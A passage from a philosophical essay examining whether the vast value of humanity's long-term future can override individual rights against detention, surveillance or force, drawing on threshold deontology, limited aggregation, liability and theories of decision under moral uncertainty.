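The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. According to Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), this position forbids killing or torturing one innocent person to save two or three others, but permits and perhaps requires the same act once enough innocent lives are at risk. Consequences count especially heavily if the act averts something horrible rather than making people very well off.

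That last detail matters for extinction. Extinction would be horrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but the absence of 10^16 later people might be either a further horror or only an enormous benefit that nobody received. A threshold deontologist could accept that the deaths override rights while denying that the missing benefit does.

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason why the right not to be tortured should yield at 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. He also argues that thresholds produce odd results. Suppose a bomb will kill 999 people in a building unless the police torture the bomber's innocent child. Under a threshold of 1,000, the torture is wrong, but it becomes permissible if one more person enters the building. An officer could apparently make it permissible by dragging in a passer-by who was safe outside, then torture the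 child to save all 1,000.

Moore compares the first problem to the old puzzle about heaps, in which no exact number of grains makes a heap, yet heaps exist. The comparison explains why the line may be blurred, but not why it lies near a thousand rather than a million. In the case of the passer-by, a defender can refuse to count any danger that the officer created to reach the threshold.

It is also unclear whether the constraint still applies once the threshold is reached. If it stops applying at 1,000 lives, the police could permissibly torture 900 children to save 1,000 people. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* avoids this result by holding that agents remain constrained at the threshold. It borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating a right, which means infringing it impermissibly.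 The police would then have to justify torturing each child, and might owe the victims compensation even if they acted rightly.

Many defenders also hold that the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a stranger's cabin to save one life, but saving one life would not justify killing the owner. In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina express such thresholds as formulas, including one that multiplies the harm by a fixed number. If that number is 1,000, the illustrative surveillance programme, which does harm equivalent to losing 80 million lives, must save 80 billion expected lives. With 10^16 future lives at stake, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by one in 125,000, compared with one in 125 million without the multiplier. If only people now alive count, the programme could never meet the threshold,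 because there are only 8 billion of them.

A multiplier gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which the harm a government does counts a thousand times as much as the harm it fails to prevent. The philosopher Saul Smilansky has therefore questioned whether such moderate views are deontological. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Cook replies that they are, because the constraint has priority and consequences only sometimes override it. Under either label, a fixed multiplier gives rights little protection against very large numbers. With 10^52 future lives, the surveillance programme would need to cut the risk by only 8 × 10^-42 to meet the threshold. Astronomical stakes therefore override rights unless rights are absolute or most of those future lives do not count towards the threshold.

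### What the stakes-sensitivity argument claims

Greaves and MacAskill do not claim that the size of the future overrides rights. In the 2021 version of their paper, the first premise of their stakes-sensitivity argument holds that people ought to choose a near-best option when three conditions are met:

- The axiological stakes, meaning the differences in value between the options, are very high.
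- "There are no serious side-constraints."
- The personal prerogatives, meaning people's permissions to favour their own interests, are comparatively minor.

The second premise is that the most important decisions people face today, such as where to donate money, meet these conditions. The principle doesn't apply to detaining somebody, because detention breaches a serious constraint. The argument even allows for the possibility that torture is wrong however much is at stake.

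In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill made the stronger claim that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", so people ought simply to do whatever is best. Both versions cite Kant's notorious view that nobody may lie even to save a friend's life, and wartime, when people accept sacrifices that would normally be too much to ask. These examples support some sensitivity to stakes, but a lie and a smaller ration are much less serious than imprisonment.

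In a note to the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their argument could justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They think not, because constraints that serious are much more plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because people can achieve almost any long-term good in a better way than by breaching them. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The history of population control supports the second reason, since Kerala and Thailand reached low birth rates without legal limits on births. But "almost any" allows exceptions, and Bostrom designed his "easy nukes" case so that milder measures would fail.

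Schmidt and Barrett adapt the argument to institutions and leave out the condition about side constraints. In their version, very high stakes outweigh other moral considerations, so consequences largely determine which institutions people should choose. They call this simple and powerful but add that many find it hard to accept, and they examine how it conflicts with justice, freedom and legitimacy.

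Even this version doesn't justify coercion by itself. A defender must add that the rights can be overridden above some threshold of benefit, that benefits to future people count towards that threshold, and that tiny chances of those benefits count too. They must also show that no milder measure would work nearly as well.

Someone might avoid these additions by arguing that side constraints bind private people but not governments. Greaves and MacAskill cite Thomas Nagel's observation that consequences tend to matter more in public morality than in private morality. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule used a related idea in 2005 to argue that if executions deter enough murders, governments may be obliged to carry them out. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* answers that a murder the state fails to deter is not morally equivalent to an execution, which is a purposeful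 killing. It adds that accepting thresholds doesn't commit anyone to the death penalty, even if executions deter murder. One study that Sunstein and Vermeule relied on estimated that each execution prevents eighteen murders, far below a threshold of 1,000 lives.

### Mogensen's objection and Chappell's defence

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the bolder 2019 principle using a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many people think the station should rescue Jones no matter how large the audience is.

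Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, letting the match continue would nevertheless produce the better outcome. It seems better to relieve a large group of slightly milder pain than to help Jones, better still to relieve a larger group of even milder pain, and so on down to the disappointment of football fans. If "better than" is transitive, the disappointment of enough fans outweighs Jones's pain. The value at stake can therefore be arbitrarily high, and it is still right to save Jones.

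Extinction is very different from a missed football match, but Mogensen's main argument uses another case. A woman called Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers well-being and grants that waiting would be better, but he doubts that it is obligatory, because the blind child would have a good life and could not have existed otherwise. Hiroko could also face the same choice so many times that the total difference in value became enormous, without acquiring a duty to wait.

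To explain this, Mogensen uses Joshua Gert's distinction between the power of a reason to justify an act and its power to require one. The chance to save a stranger's life at great personal risk justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but it doesn't require anybody to take the risk, even if they would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. Mogensen suggests that the prospect of a happy life gives people a reason to create it that has considerable justifying strength but no requiring strength. The prospect of a miserable life can require people not to create it.

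If that is right, 10^16 possible happy lives cannot oblige a government to coerce anyone. They might still permit coercion, since if the chance to create one happy life can excuse breaking a promise, the chance to create 10^16 may excuse violating a right. To rule that out, a defender of rights would have to add that the value of creating happy people cannot justify force against those already alive. Mogensen doesn't apply his view to coercion.

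Richard Yetter Chappell defends the 2021 principle against Charlotte Unruh, who holds that the duty to help others is limited and that people need not make the future go as well as possible. Chappell asks her to imagine that someone is drowning and that she could send a robot lifeguard by pressing a button, without any sacrifice on her part. He thinks it would be indecent not to press it merely because the rescue did nothing for one's favourite cause. If a second button supported the arts and only one of the two could work, a personal preference for the arts might justify pressing the second, but clearly not if the first prevented a genocide.

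Chappell stresses that the principle is modest. It applies only where no serious constraint stands in the way, so even someone who believes that rights are absolute can accept it. This answers Unruh well, but it also means that Chappell's defence does not support overriding rights. He also argues that the relevant "ought" is the one that guides a good person's deliberation, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey it. Someone can admire a donor who gives her savings to benefit the far future without thinking that the police should make her neighbours do the same.

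### A right worth a thousand lives

Suppose that a suspect's right not to be detained gives way once his detention would save 1,000 expected lives, and that detaining him cuts the risk of extinction by 10^-10, or one in ten billion. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the expected gain is 10^16 × 10^-10 = 10^6, or a million lives, so the right yields. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the gain is 8 × 10^9 × 10^-10 = 0.8 lives, so the right stands. (The gain is only 0.4 if each death counts as the loss of forty years out of eighty.)

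The next table shows the cut in risk required at different thresholds. The middle column uses Thorstad's simple model, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century and ten billion lives per century.

| Expected lives needed to override the right | 10^16 future lives | 5 × 10^10 future lives | Only the 8 billion now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 8 million |
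| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 80 |

Raising the threshold from 1,000 lives to a million makes the required cut in risk a thousand times larger, while leaving out the 10^16 future people makes it more than a million times larger. For someone who accepts thresholds, which lives count may therefore matter more than exactly where the threshold lies.

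### Do people who may never exist have claims?

One way to exclude those lives is to hold that only another person's claim can override a right. Schmidt and Barrett ask who would have been treated unjustly if no future people came to exist. If the answer is "nobody", only the claims of the 8 billion people now alive weigh against a suspect's right, however valuable a long future would be. A person can hold this view and still regard extinction as a far greater loss than 8 billion deaths, because she denies only that the additional loss can justify force.

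Greaves and MacAskill reply to a related argument by pointing to climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are, yet governments plainly ought to act anyway. But the people living on a hotter planet can complain about the conditions they inherit, whereas extinction would leave nobody to complain. The reply therefore works better for catastrophes that leave people alive in terrible conditions, such as a permanent tyranny.

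If the only future people with claims are those who will exist, the victims of a lasting tyranny count in full, while the people whom extinction would prevent from existing don't count at all. This is awkward for advocates of coercion, because a panopticon that slightly reduced the risk of extinction but made permanent tyranny slightly more likely could then be wrong even if the future held 10^52 lives.

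### Can small chances add up against one person?

Even the living may have only weak claims against the suspect, who may lose years of freedom if detained. Detaining him cuts each person's risk of dying in the catastrophe by one in ten billion. For somebody who would lose forty years of life by dying in it, that is an expected gain of about an eighth of a second.

According to Alex Voorhoeve's 2014 theory of competing claims, smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. Enough people facing paralysis might together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with mild headaches could. If people judge claims *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anybody knows what will happen, an eighth of a second looks much more like a headache, so the total wouldn't count against the larger claim, whether it was 0.8 lives or a million.

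Emma Curran argues that future people typically have very weak claims to measures against extinction, whether judged by their prospects in advance or by what eventually happens to them. Karri Heikkinen likewise finds that strong longtermism conflicts with views that limit adding up people's claims, and traces the conflict to the stakes principle. Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would also deny some clear duties. A British soldier in the Second World War, a voter and a person cutting her carbon emissions each make a minute difference to any particular person, yet at least some of them have a duty to act.

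Greaves and MacAskill concede in a note, however, that none of these people has to give up a chance to save many identified lives, so the cases may differ in a relevant way. Coercion differs even more, because the official imposes a certain loss on an identified person. The soldier example supports a duty to make sacrifices oneself, but showing that other people may impose them requires a further argument.

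Mogensen offers a stronger reason against ignoring small chances. If one dying patient always had priority over people who each faced a small risk, a government would have to treat him instead of vaccinating the population, even if the vaccine saved millions or billions of lives, which is very hard to believe. A defender of limited aggregation can answer that failing to treat a patient is less serious than locking him up, and apply the strict rule only to acts that infringe rights. But the rule would still forbid a short quarantine that gave each of a billion people slightly better odds of survival.

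Universal measures raise a different problem because the people who bear the burden might also benefit. If only people now alive count, the surveillance programme breaks even when it cuts the risk by two percentage points. If it cuts the risk by more, each person has better prospects with it than without it, and justifying it doesn't require adding up claims across people. If it cuts the risk by less, each person has worse prospects with it, and only the interests of future people could justify it.

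A case devised by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk makes side constraints harder to defend. As *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* retells it, a train is about to kill two people, and pushing a third off a bridge would stop it. Most deontologists forbid the push. Now suppose that all three people are hidden in suitcases, nobody knows who is where, and each is equally likely to be on the bridge. Pushing then raises everyone's chance of survival from one in three to two in three. Deontologists must either defend a rule that gives each person worse odds or accept that a person may be used in this way because nobody knows who he is, even though the same push would be wrong once somebody opened the suitcases.

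The case supports coercion only if everyone faces the same risk. Governments rarely choose suspects at random, and a surveillance system would probably burden dissidents and unpopular minorities more than other people. Those groups could reasonably deny that the system improved their prospects, even if it improved the average person's.

### When the harm is uncertain

A theory of rights also needs a rule for cases in which nobody knows whether an act will violate someone's rights. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to stop it. He may be a murderer, in which case a deontologist could permit the shot, or he may be an innocent man who doesn't know what he is doing.

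Suppose the rule permits shooting if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. If that chance is 4%, the shot is permissible. Now suppose a second skier, on another slope, threatens ten other people and also has a 4% chance of being innocent. The second shot is permissible too, but the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96^2, or 7.8%. That exceeds the limit, so the rule seems to forbid taking both shots even though it permits each one.

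In a 2010 paper on lexical priority, the view that some moral considerations always defeat others, Michael Huemer raises the same problem for the rule against punishing innocent people. If no benefit could justify even a small chance of punishing an innocent person, every court would have to close. If the rule allows chances below a certain level, the combined chance will exceed that level after enough trials, even though each conviction was permissible.

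A reasonable reply is that rights belong to individuals, so each defendant can complain about his own chance of wrongful punishment but has no special complaint about the chance that somebody suffers it. This reply avoids the contradiction. It also counts against Bostrom's imagined policy of detaining people with a 1% chance of planning to destroy a city, because each of them can object that he is 99% likely to be innocent.

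Uncertainty about the benefit is a harder problem. If the threshold is 1,000 *expected* lives, a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10^16 people counts the same as saving a million people, which is enough to justify detention, although the official would almost certainly infringe the suspect's right without saving anyone. If the threshold is 1,000 lives *actually* saved, the detention would usually be wrong, but the official could find out whether it was only afterwards.

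She might instead require both a horrible danger and a good chance, say one in two, that coercion will avert it. Moore seems to have had real emergencies of this kind in mind, and he thought that almost no interrogator would ever face one serious enough to justify torture. But this requirement would rule out a worldwide technology ban that had a one-in-100 chance of preventing extinction, even though the ban would save the equivalent of 40 million lives among people now alive. A lower requirement would allow the ban, but would face the same objections as any other cut-off for small probabilities.

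### Those who create the danger and those who don't

These thresholds protect people who have done nothing to lose their rights. Someone who attacks another person gives up part of that protection, and the victim can justifiably fight back even when the stakes are not astronomical. Philosophers call the attacker *liable* to defensive force, meaning that necessary and proportionate force does not wrong him. Schmidt and Barrett note that even libertarians often allow the state to restrict one person's actions to protect another's safety.

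This makes some of the coercion discussed in the literature on existential risk much easier to defend. Suppose a scientist plans an experiment with a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing everybody. She would impose 0.8 expected deaths on other people now alive. American drivers cause about 40,000 deaths a year, or one for every 6,000 drivers, so the experiment would be nearly 5,000 times as dangerous to other people as a year of ordinary driving. A government could forbid it without appealing to future generations, much as it forbids drunk driving. The ban wouldn't have to meet a threshold of 1,000 lives, because nobody has a right to impose such a danger on others without their consent.

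Bostrom's case for attacking states that refuse to regulate a lethal technology relies on the same idea, since he describes their refusal as aggression. But liability attaches to people, and a strike on a laboratory or a data centre would also endanger cleaners, neighbours and, if it started a war, whole cities. In the earlier example, enforcing a halt to AI carried a one-in-fifty risk of nuclear war and broke even if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If harm to bystanders counts ten times as much as harm prevented, enforcement must cut the risk by ten points to break even. A government that foresaw nuclear retaliation could hardly ignore the resulting deaths, even if, as defenders of enforcement might argue, the state that launched the missiles would be mainly responsible for them.

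Philosophers disagree about how responsible people must be for a threat before they are liable to defensive force. Jeff McMahan thinks a careful driver whose car unexpectedly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian is liable, because she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk. Others think she has done nothing to lose her rights. Many AI engineers and biologists resemble the careful driver more than a deliberate attacker, since they believe their work is safe and its benefits justify it.

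Nozick proposed a compromise for risky but ordinary activities. The state may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, but those who gain from the ban must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. Bostrom's suggestion to compensate the people of the offending country is similar. The compromise fits limits on experiments or computing power better than it fits detention, because a researcher can be paid for a cancelled project, but no obvious sum makes up for years of detention.

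Even on McMahan's view, most people under universal surveillance would be bystanders. If one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the system would watch 8,000 dangerous people and nearly 8 billion others. A government couldn't show that each person is liable by citing her one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. That figure reflects how little the government knows about her, and being hard to distinguish from a murderer doesn't make her liable to anything.

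## What does moral uncertainty change?

An official who accepts the case for a suspect's rights may still think it could be wrong. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which moral theory is right rather than about the facts. She might know exactly how much detaining the suspect would reduce the risk of extinction, yet not know whether 10^16 possible people can outweigh one man's liberty.

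Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that moral uncertainty changes what anyone ought to do. On their view, if the suspect has a right to go free, detaining him is wrong however carefully the official weighed the alternatives. But the official has to act before she knows which moral theory is true, and other philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding under that uncertainty.

### Weighing theories by confidence

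*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Its default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The official applies this rule by multiplying each theory's score for an option by her confidence in that theory, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

The rule has intuitive appeal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is harmless and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, she should probably give it up.

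Now suppose that detaining the suspect would cut the risk of extinction by 10^-8. The official has 1% confidence in a long-term view that gives rights no special weight and counts all 10^16 future lives, so detention gains 10^8 lives. She has 99% confidence in a rights view on which detaining him without strong proof is, on balance, as bad as losing 10^4 lives. If both figures belong on the same scale, the expected choiceworthiness of detention, compared with leaving him free, is:

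0.01 × 10^8 − 0.99 × 10^4 = 10^6 − 9,900 = 990,100

So she should detain him, even though she is 99% sure that this is a serious wrong. The verdict would be the same at any confidence in the long-term view above about one in 10,000. With 10^52 future lives, a confidence of one in 10^40 would be enough.

The rule can also protect rights when the stakes are ordinary. If she were 99% sure of the long-term view, but detention would save only 50 lives, the expected gain would be 49.5 and the expected loss 100, so she should leave the suspect free. A small doubt can therefore keep a confident consequentialist from detaining someone, but not when the gain is 10^8 lives.

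This looks like fanaticism about theories instead of outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises when people are unsure of the facts, and that the best solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too. But ignoring tiny probabilities would not always help. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of preventing extinction, and the official gives 1% confidence to the theory that favours it. The combined chance is one in 10,000, which is too high for most thresholds to exclude.

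### Putting theories on one scale

The calculation depends on how the values of the two theories are compared. It treats detaining the suspect as being as bad as losing 10,000 lives. If detention were as bad as losing 1.1 million, the calculation would come out against it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that different theories may share a universal scale, but critics doubt it. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) points out that absolutists recognise only permissions and prohibitions, while some utilitarians recognise only better and worse outcomes.

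One response is normalisation, which adjusts the theories' scores so that each theory has equal influence before weighting. The simplest method sets the difference between each theory's best and worst options at 1. Compared with leaving the suspect free, detention then scores +1 on the long-term view and −1 on the rights view. The weighted sum is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the official leaves the suspect free. When theories share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread. With only two options, this gives the same verdict.

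Adding a third option can change the verdict. Suppose the police could also detain 999 of the suspect's neighbours, which would not reduce the risk. In the next table, the worst option on each view scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Option | Long-term view | Rights view | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain nobody | 0 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Detain the suspect | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Detain him and 999 neighbours | just under 1 | 0 | 0.010 |

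Adding the mass detention makes detaining the suspect the top-ranked option. On the rights view, the mass detention is a thousand times as bad, so including it stretches the scale and the wrong done to one man counts for very little. A minister could get the suspect's detention approved by adding an atrocity to the list of options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same weakness using a grant-maker who receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals. Neither of his theories favours the proposal, but receiving it can change which of the others he should fund.

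They suggest ignoring, when setting the scale, any option that is worse than some alternative on one theory and no better on the others. This excludes the mass detention in the example. But if detaining the neighbours as well reduced the risk by even 1% more than detaining the suspect alone, mass detention would still count in setting the scale, and the official should again detain the suspect.

The scales could instead cover every possible act. Suppose the long-term scale runs from extinction to 10^16 future lives, and the rights scale runs from detaining nobody to detaining all 8 billion people. After weighting by confidence, detaining the suspect gains 1 × 10^-10 on the long-term scale and loses 1.24 × 10^-10 on the rights scale, so the case for detention narrowly fails. If the official's confidence in the long-term view rose from 1% to 2%, the gain would exceed the loss. Normalisation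 stops the 10^8 lives from automatically deciding the matter, but the answer then depends on the choice of endpoints.

### Favourite theories and moral parliaments

A simpler rule is "my favourite theory", under which people follow the theory they find most likely. The official is 99% confident in the rights view, so she leaves the suspect free. But suppose her 99% is split equally among 110 slightly different versions of the rights view, giving each 0.9%. The long-term view, with 1%, becomes her favourite, and under this rule she should detain him. "My favourite option" avoids this problem because under it she chooses the act most likely to be permissible, which is still to leave him free.

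Neither rule depends on how much is at stake. If the official became 51% confident in the long-term view, both would require her to detain a thousand people for a tiny net gain, even though she is 49% confident that doing so is terribly wrong. *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues against both rules and in favour of maximising expected choiceworthiness whenever people can calculate it.

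Bostrom, whose calculations did much to make the stakes look astronomical, sketched a different approach, using a "parliamentary model" as a metaphor (Bostrom 2009). *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops the model. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, though the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

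The official's parliament has one long-term delegate and 99 rights delegates, who all expect a 1% chance of detention if they don't compromise. The rights delegates consider detention as bad as losing 10^4 lives, so they would accept anything less bad than losing 100 lives to remove that chance. The long-term delegate values detention at 10^8 lives, so he would give up the chance for anything worth more than a million lives. They can therefore agree on any measure that cuts the risk by more than 10^-10 and is morally less bad than losing 100 lives, such as better locks on the laboratory that the suspect might rob. If the official cannot think of such a measure, the delegates vote 99 to 1 against detention and the suspect stays free.

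Newberry and Ord concede that a moral parliament can contradict itself. Suppose the official divides her confidence equally among three theories, which rank universal surveillance, detaining suspects and doing nothing as follows:

- Surveillance is best, detention second and doing nothing worst.
- Detention is best, doing nothing second and surveillance worst.
- Doing nothing is best, surveillance second and detention worst.

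When the delegates vote on two options at a time, two thirds prefer surveillance to detention, two thirds prefer detention to doing nothing, and two thirds prefer doing nothing to surveillance. The outcome depends on which pair the official considers. Newberry and Ord say that deciding more questions together reduces the problem, but an agenda covering everything she might ever do would be impossible to work through.

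### Bargaining without a common scale

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Each theory has an imaginary representative, who works out how much they would gain from each possible agreement compared with the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the representatives failed to agree. The formula raises each representative's gain to the power of the person's confidence in that theory, multiplies the results and selects the agreement with the largest product.

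Suppose the only options are to detain the suspect or leave him free, the representatives can agree on a lottery, and the disagreement point gives each of them the worse option on their own view. If x is the chance of detention, the product is:

(10^8 × x)^0.01 × (10^4 × (1 − x))^0.99

The product is largest when x is 0.01, so the bargain is a 1% chance of detention. Replacing 10^8 with 10^44 would multiply the product by the same factor for every value of x, so the bargain no longer depends on the size of the future. Finding it also doesn't require knowing how many lives a right is worth.

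Few people would want an official to decide a suspect's liberty by lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone has 10% confidence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. They could either accept the lottery or tell her to take the option it makes most likely, which is not to push. One of them finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Taking the most likely option would leave the suspect free.

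The choice of disagreement point can also bring back the problem of the neighbours. Suppose the police will detain all thousand people if the representatives fail to agree. The rights representative would accept the detention of one man to prevent this, and the long-term representative has no reason to accept less. They then agree to detain him for certain, although the official has only 1% confidence in the theory that favours it. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid such threats by giving each representative control of a share of the decision-maker's resources, or a share of the chances in a lottery, equal to the decision-maker's confidence in that representative's theory.

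Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's published 2024 paper describes bargaining as neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Prohibitions that never give way

Some rights views forbid detaining an innocent person whatever the stakes. If such a theory treats the wrong as infinitely bad, even one-in-a-billion confidence in it makes the expected choiceworthiness of detention minus infinity. The theory then outweighs the 10^8 lives as completely as those lives outweighed the ordinary rights view. If the official also has some confidence in a theory on which letting humanity die out is infinitely bad, the sum is undefined.

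MacAskill and colleagues consider a lie that would save ten lives. One of their two proposals for such cases is to treat absolutism as only a ranking, in which lying is worse than not lying by no specified amount. They would then use the Borda rule, a voting method that awards points by rank, so a theory held with 1% confidence could not outvote all the others.

The other way is to change what the theories have in common. If they agree on the value of saving a life, the absolutist must regard lying as infinitely worse than letting people die. If they agree instead on how bad lying is, the absolutist must regard saving lives as having almost no value by comparison. MacAskill and colleagues find the first assumption more plausible, but they suggest dividing one's confidence between the two. Lying is then the better option if utilitarianism on the second scale gets at least one ninety-ninth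 as much confidence as absolutism.

That may be a sensible answer about lying, but it is alarming in the suspect's case. If a utilitarian regards his detention as no worse than one death, the gain of 10^8 lives is at least 100 million times as large. On the second scale, utilitarianism could then outweigh absolutism even if we had only about one hundred-millionth as much confidence in it. So this method keeps absolutism from deciding every case only by making the verdict depend on the size of the future.

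It may be a mistake to express an absolute prohibition as a number of lives. A threshold deontologist can say roughly how many lives would override a right, and an official can use that figure. An absolutist denies that any number would override it, so an official who supplies one is no longer considering the absolutist's theory.

*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* shows how absolutists can deal with risk without such a number. It rejects any option that another stochastically dominates, as Tarsney's permissive rule for risky choices does. In the simplest case, the safe act dominates the risky one when the risky act is more than 50% likely to break a constraint. That rules out detaining a man who is 99% likely to be innocent, however many future people are at stake. But the result relies on deontological assumptions about the value of acts. If the official also has some confidence in a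 theory that counts lives, detention may offer a better chance of an enormous gain, and then leaving him free no longer dominates.

### Money for safety, a veto on force

Bargaining between moral theories suggests a compromise in which the representative of the long-term view gets money to reduce the danger and the representative of rights gets a veto on force. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She splits her confidence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian representative cares much more about where the money goes, while the common-sense representative cares much more about the killing. Under the Nash rule, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk.

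The next table uses their figures, with force in place of killing. The last column adds an invented case in which money achieves little and only force works.

| Option | Rights view | Long-term view if money works | Long-term view if only force works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund safety and use force | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fund safety without force | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| Fund the homeless and use force | −9 | −9 | 9 |
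| Fund the homeless without force | 10 | −10 | −10 |

If funding safety works, and the disagreement point is −10 on both views, the rule selects funding safety without force when confidence in the long-term view is between 5% and 95%. At 1% confidence, it gives a fifth of the money to safety and still rules out force. An absolutist representative would give up more money, because no amount could make up for the slightest chance of a forbidden act. The long-term representative could then get the whole budget in return for giving up a 1% chance of force.

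The bargain is much weaker if only force works, because both representatives then care mainly about the same thing. Once confidence in the long-term view exceeds 5%, the bargain includes some chance of force, roughly equal to that confidence. If the official takes whichever action the bargain makes most likely, the veto holds until her confidence in the long-term view reaches about 50%. When money works, force enters the bargain at 95% but is unlikely at first, so the veto holds until 97.5%. At 1% she would still refuse to use force, even if nothing else would work.

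That refusal is easier to defend when the danger is remote. In a case like "easy nukes", where milder measures fail and whole cities are at risk, many rights-based views would permit some force to protect people alive today. The two representatives might therefore agree. They disagree most when force would cut the risk by only 10^-8 and nearly all the benefit would go to future generations. The long-term representative could then ask for the money to be spent on finding an alternative to force.

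The compromise also depends on deciding about money and force together. If the woman in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example treats her two choices separately, the Nash rule requires a coin toss for each, and she may end up killing somebody. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bargain over all the plans they can decide on now, so she should consider both choices at once. A cabinet can likewise settle a safety budget and the limits of police powers at one meeting. But a later cabinet might reopen the question of force after the money has been spent. If its confidence in the long-term view were above 50%, a new bargain about force alone could remove the veto, even though the funding promised in exchange for it had already been provided.

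## Should those who judge by outcomes refuse coercion?

A consequentialist judges every act by its outcome and has no separate theory of rights to weigh against outcomes, so she seems bound to detain a suspect if doing so would save 10 million lives in expectation. She can still refuse if officials who calculate case by case get worse results than officials who follow a firm rule against coercion.

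### Aiming at the best outcome without calculating

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (Railton 1984) describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to concentrate on the game itself, and his results improve. He still wants to win, but thinking about winning during a match makes him play worse. Railton draws a similar distinction in ethics. Subjective consequentialists try to work out which act would do the most good whenever they face a choice. Objective consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person chooses it. A "sophisticated consequentialist" tries to lead a life that meets the objective standard, and calculates only where calculating helps.

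Such a person may sometimes knowingly do the wrong thing. Railton's example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and normally sees her every other week. When she seems depressed, he pays for an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But a man willing to stay home and donate the fare would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and do less good over his life. Similarly, an official who would never detain an innocent person could have the best character for her job, even if it occasionally led her to the wrong decision.

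The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as not killing or stealing. At the critical level, they work out which principles or acts have the best consequences. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) discussed situations in which people seem to have incompatible duties. In a later book, Hare contrasted an archangel, who thinks critically without error or favouritism, with a "prole", who can only follow intuitive principles. The online guide *Philosophers* explains that real people need both kinds of thinking but are not very good at the critical kind.

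Hare wanted people to think critically when their principles conflict and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Two-level utilitarianism*, when there is "something highly unusual about the case". McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that principles conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would have to think critically very often. A threat of extinction meets both of Hare's conditions, because it sets liberty against safety and has no precedent. Under his theory, the official would therefore go back to calculating outcomes in the cases where a rule against coercion would matter most.

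### A rule has to protect the future too

Showing that officials who calculate are usually wrong is not enough. Railton points out in a note that how often people act rightly settles the matter only if every decision has equal stakes. If the stakes differ, a few great successes could outweigh many failures.

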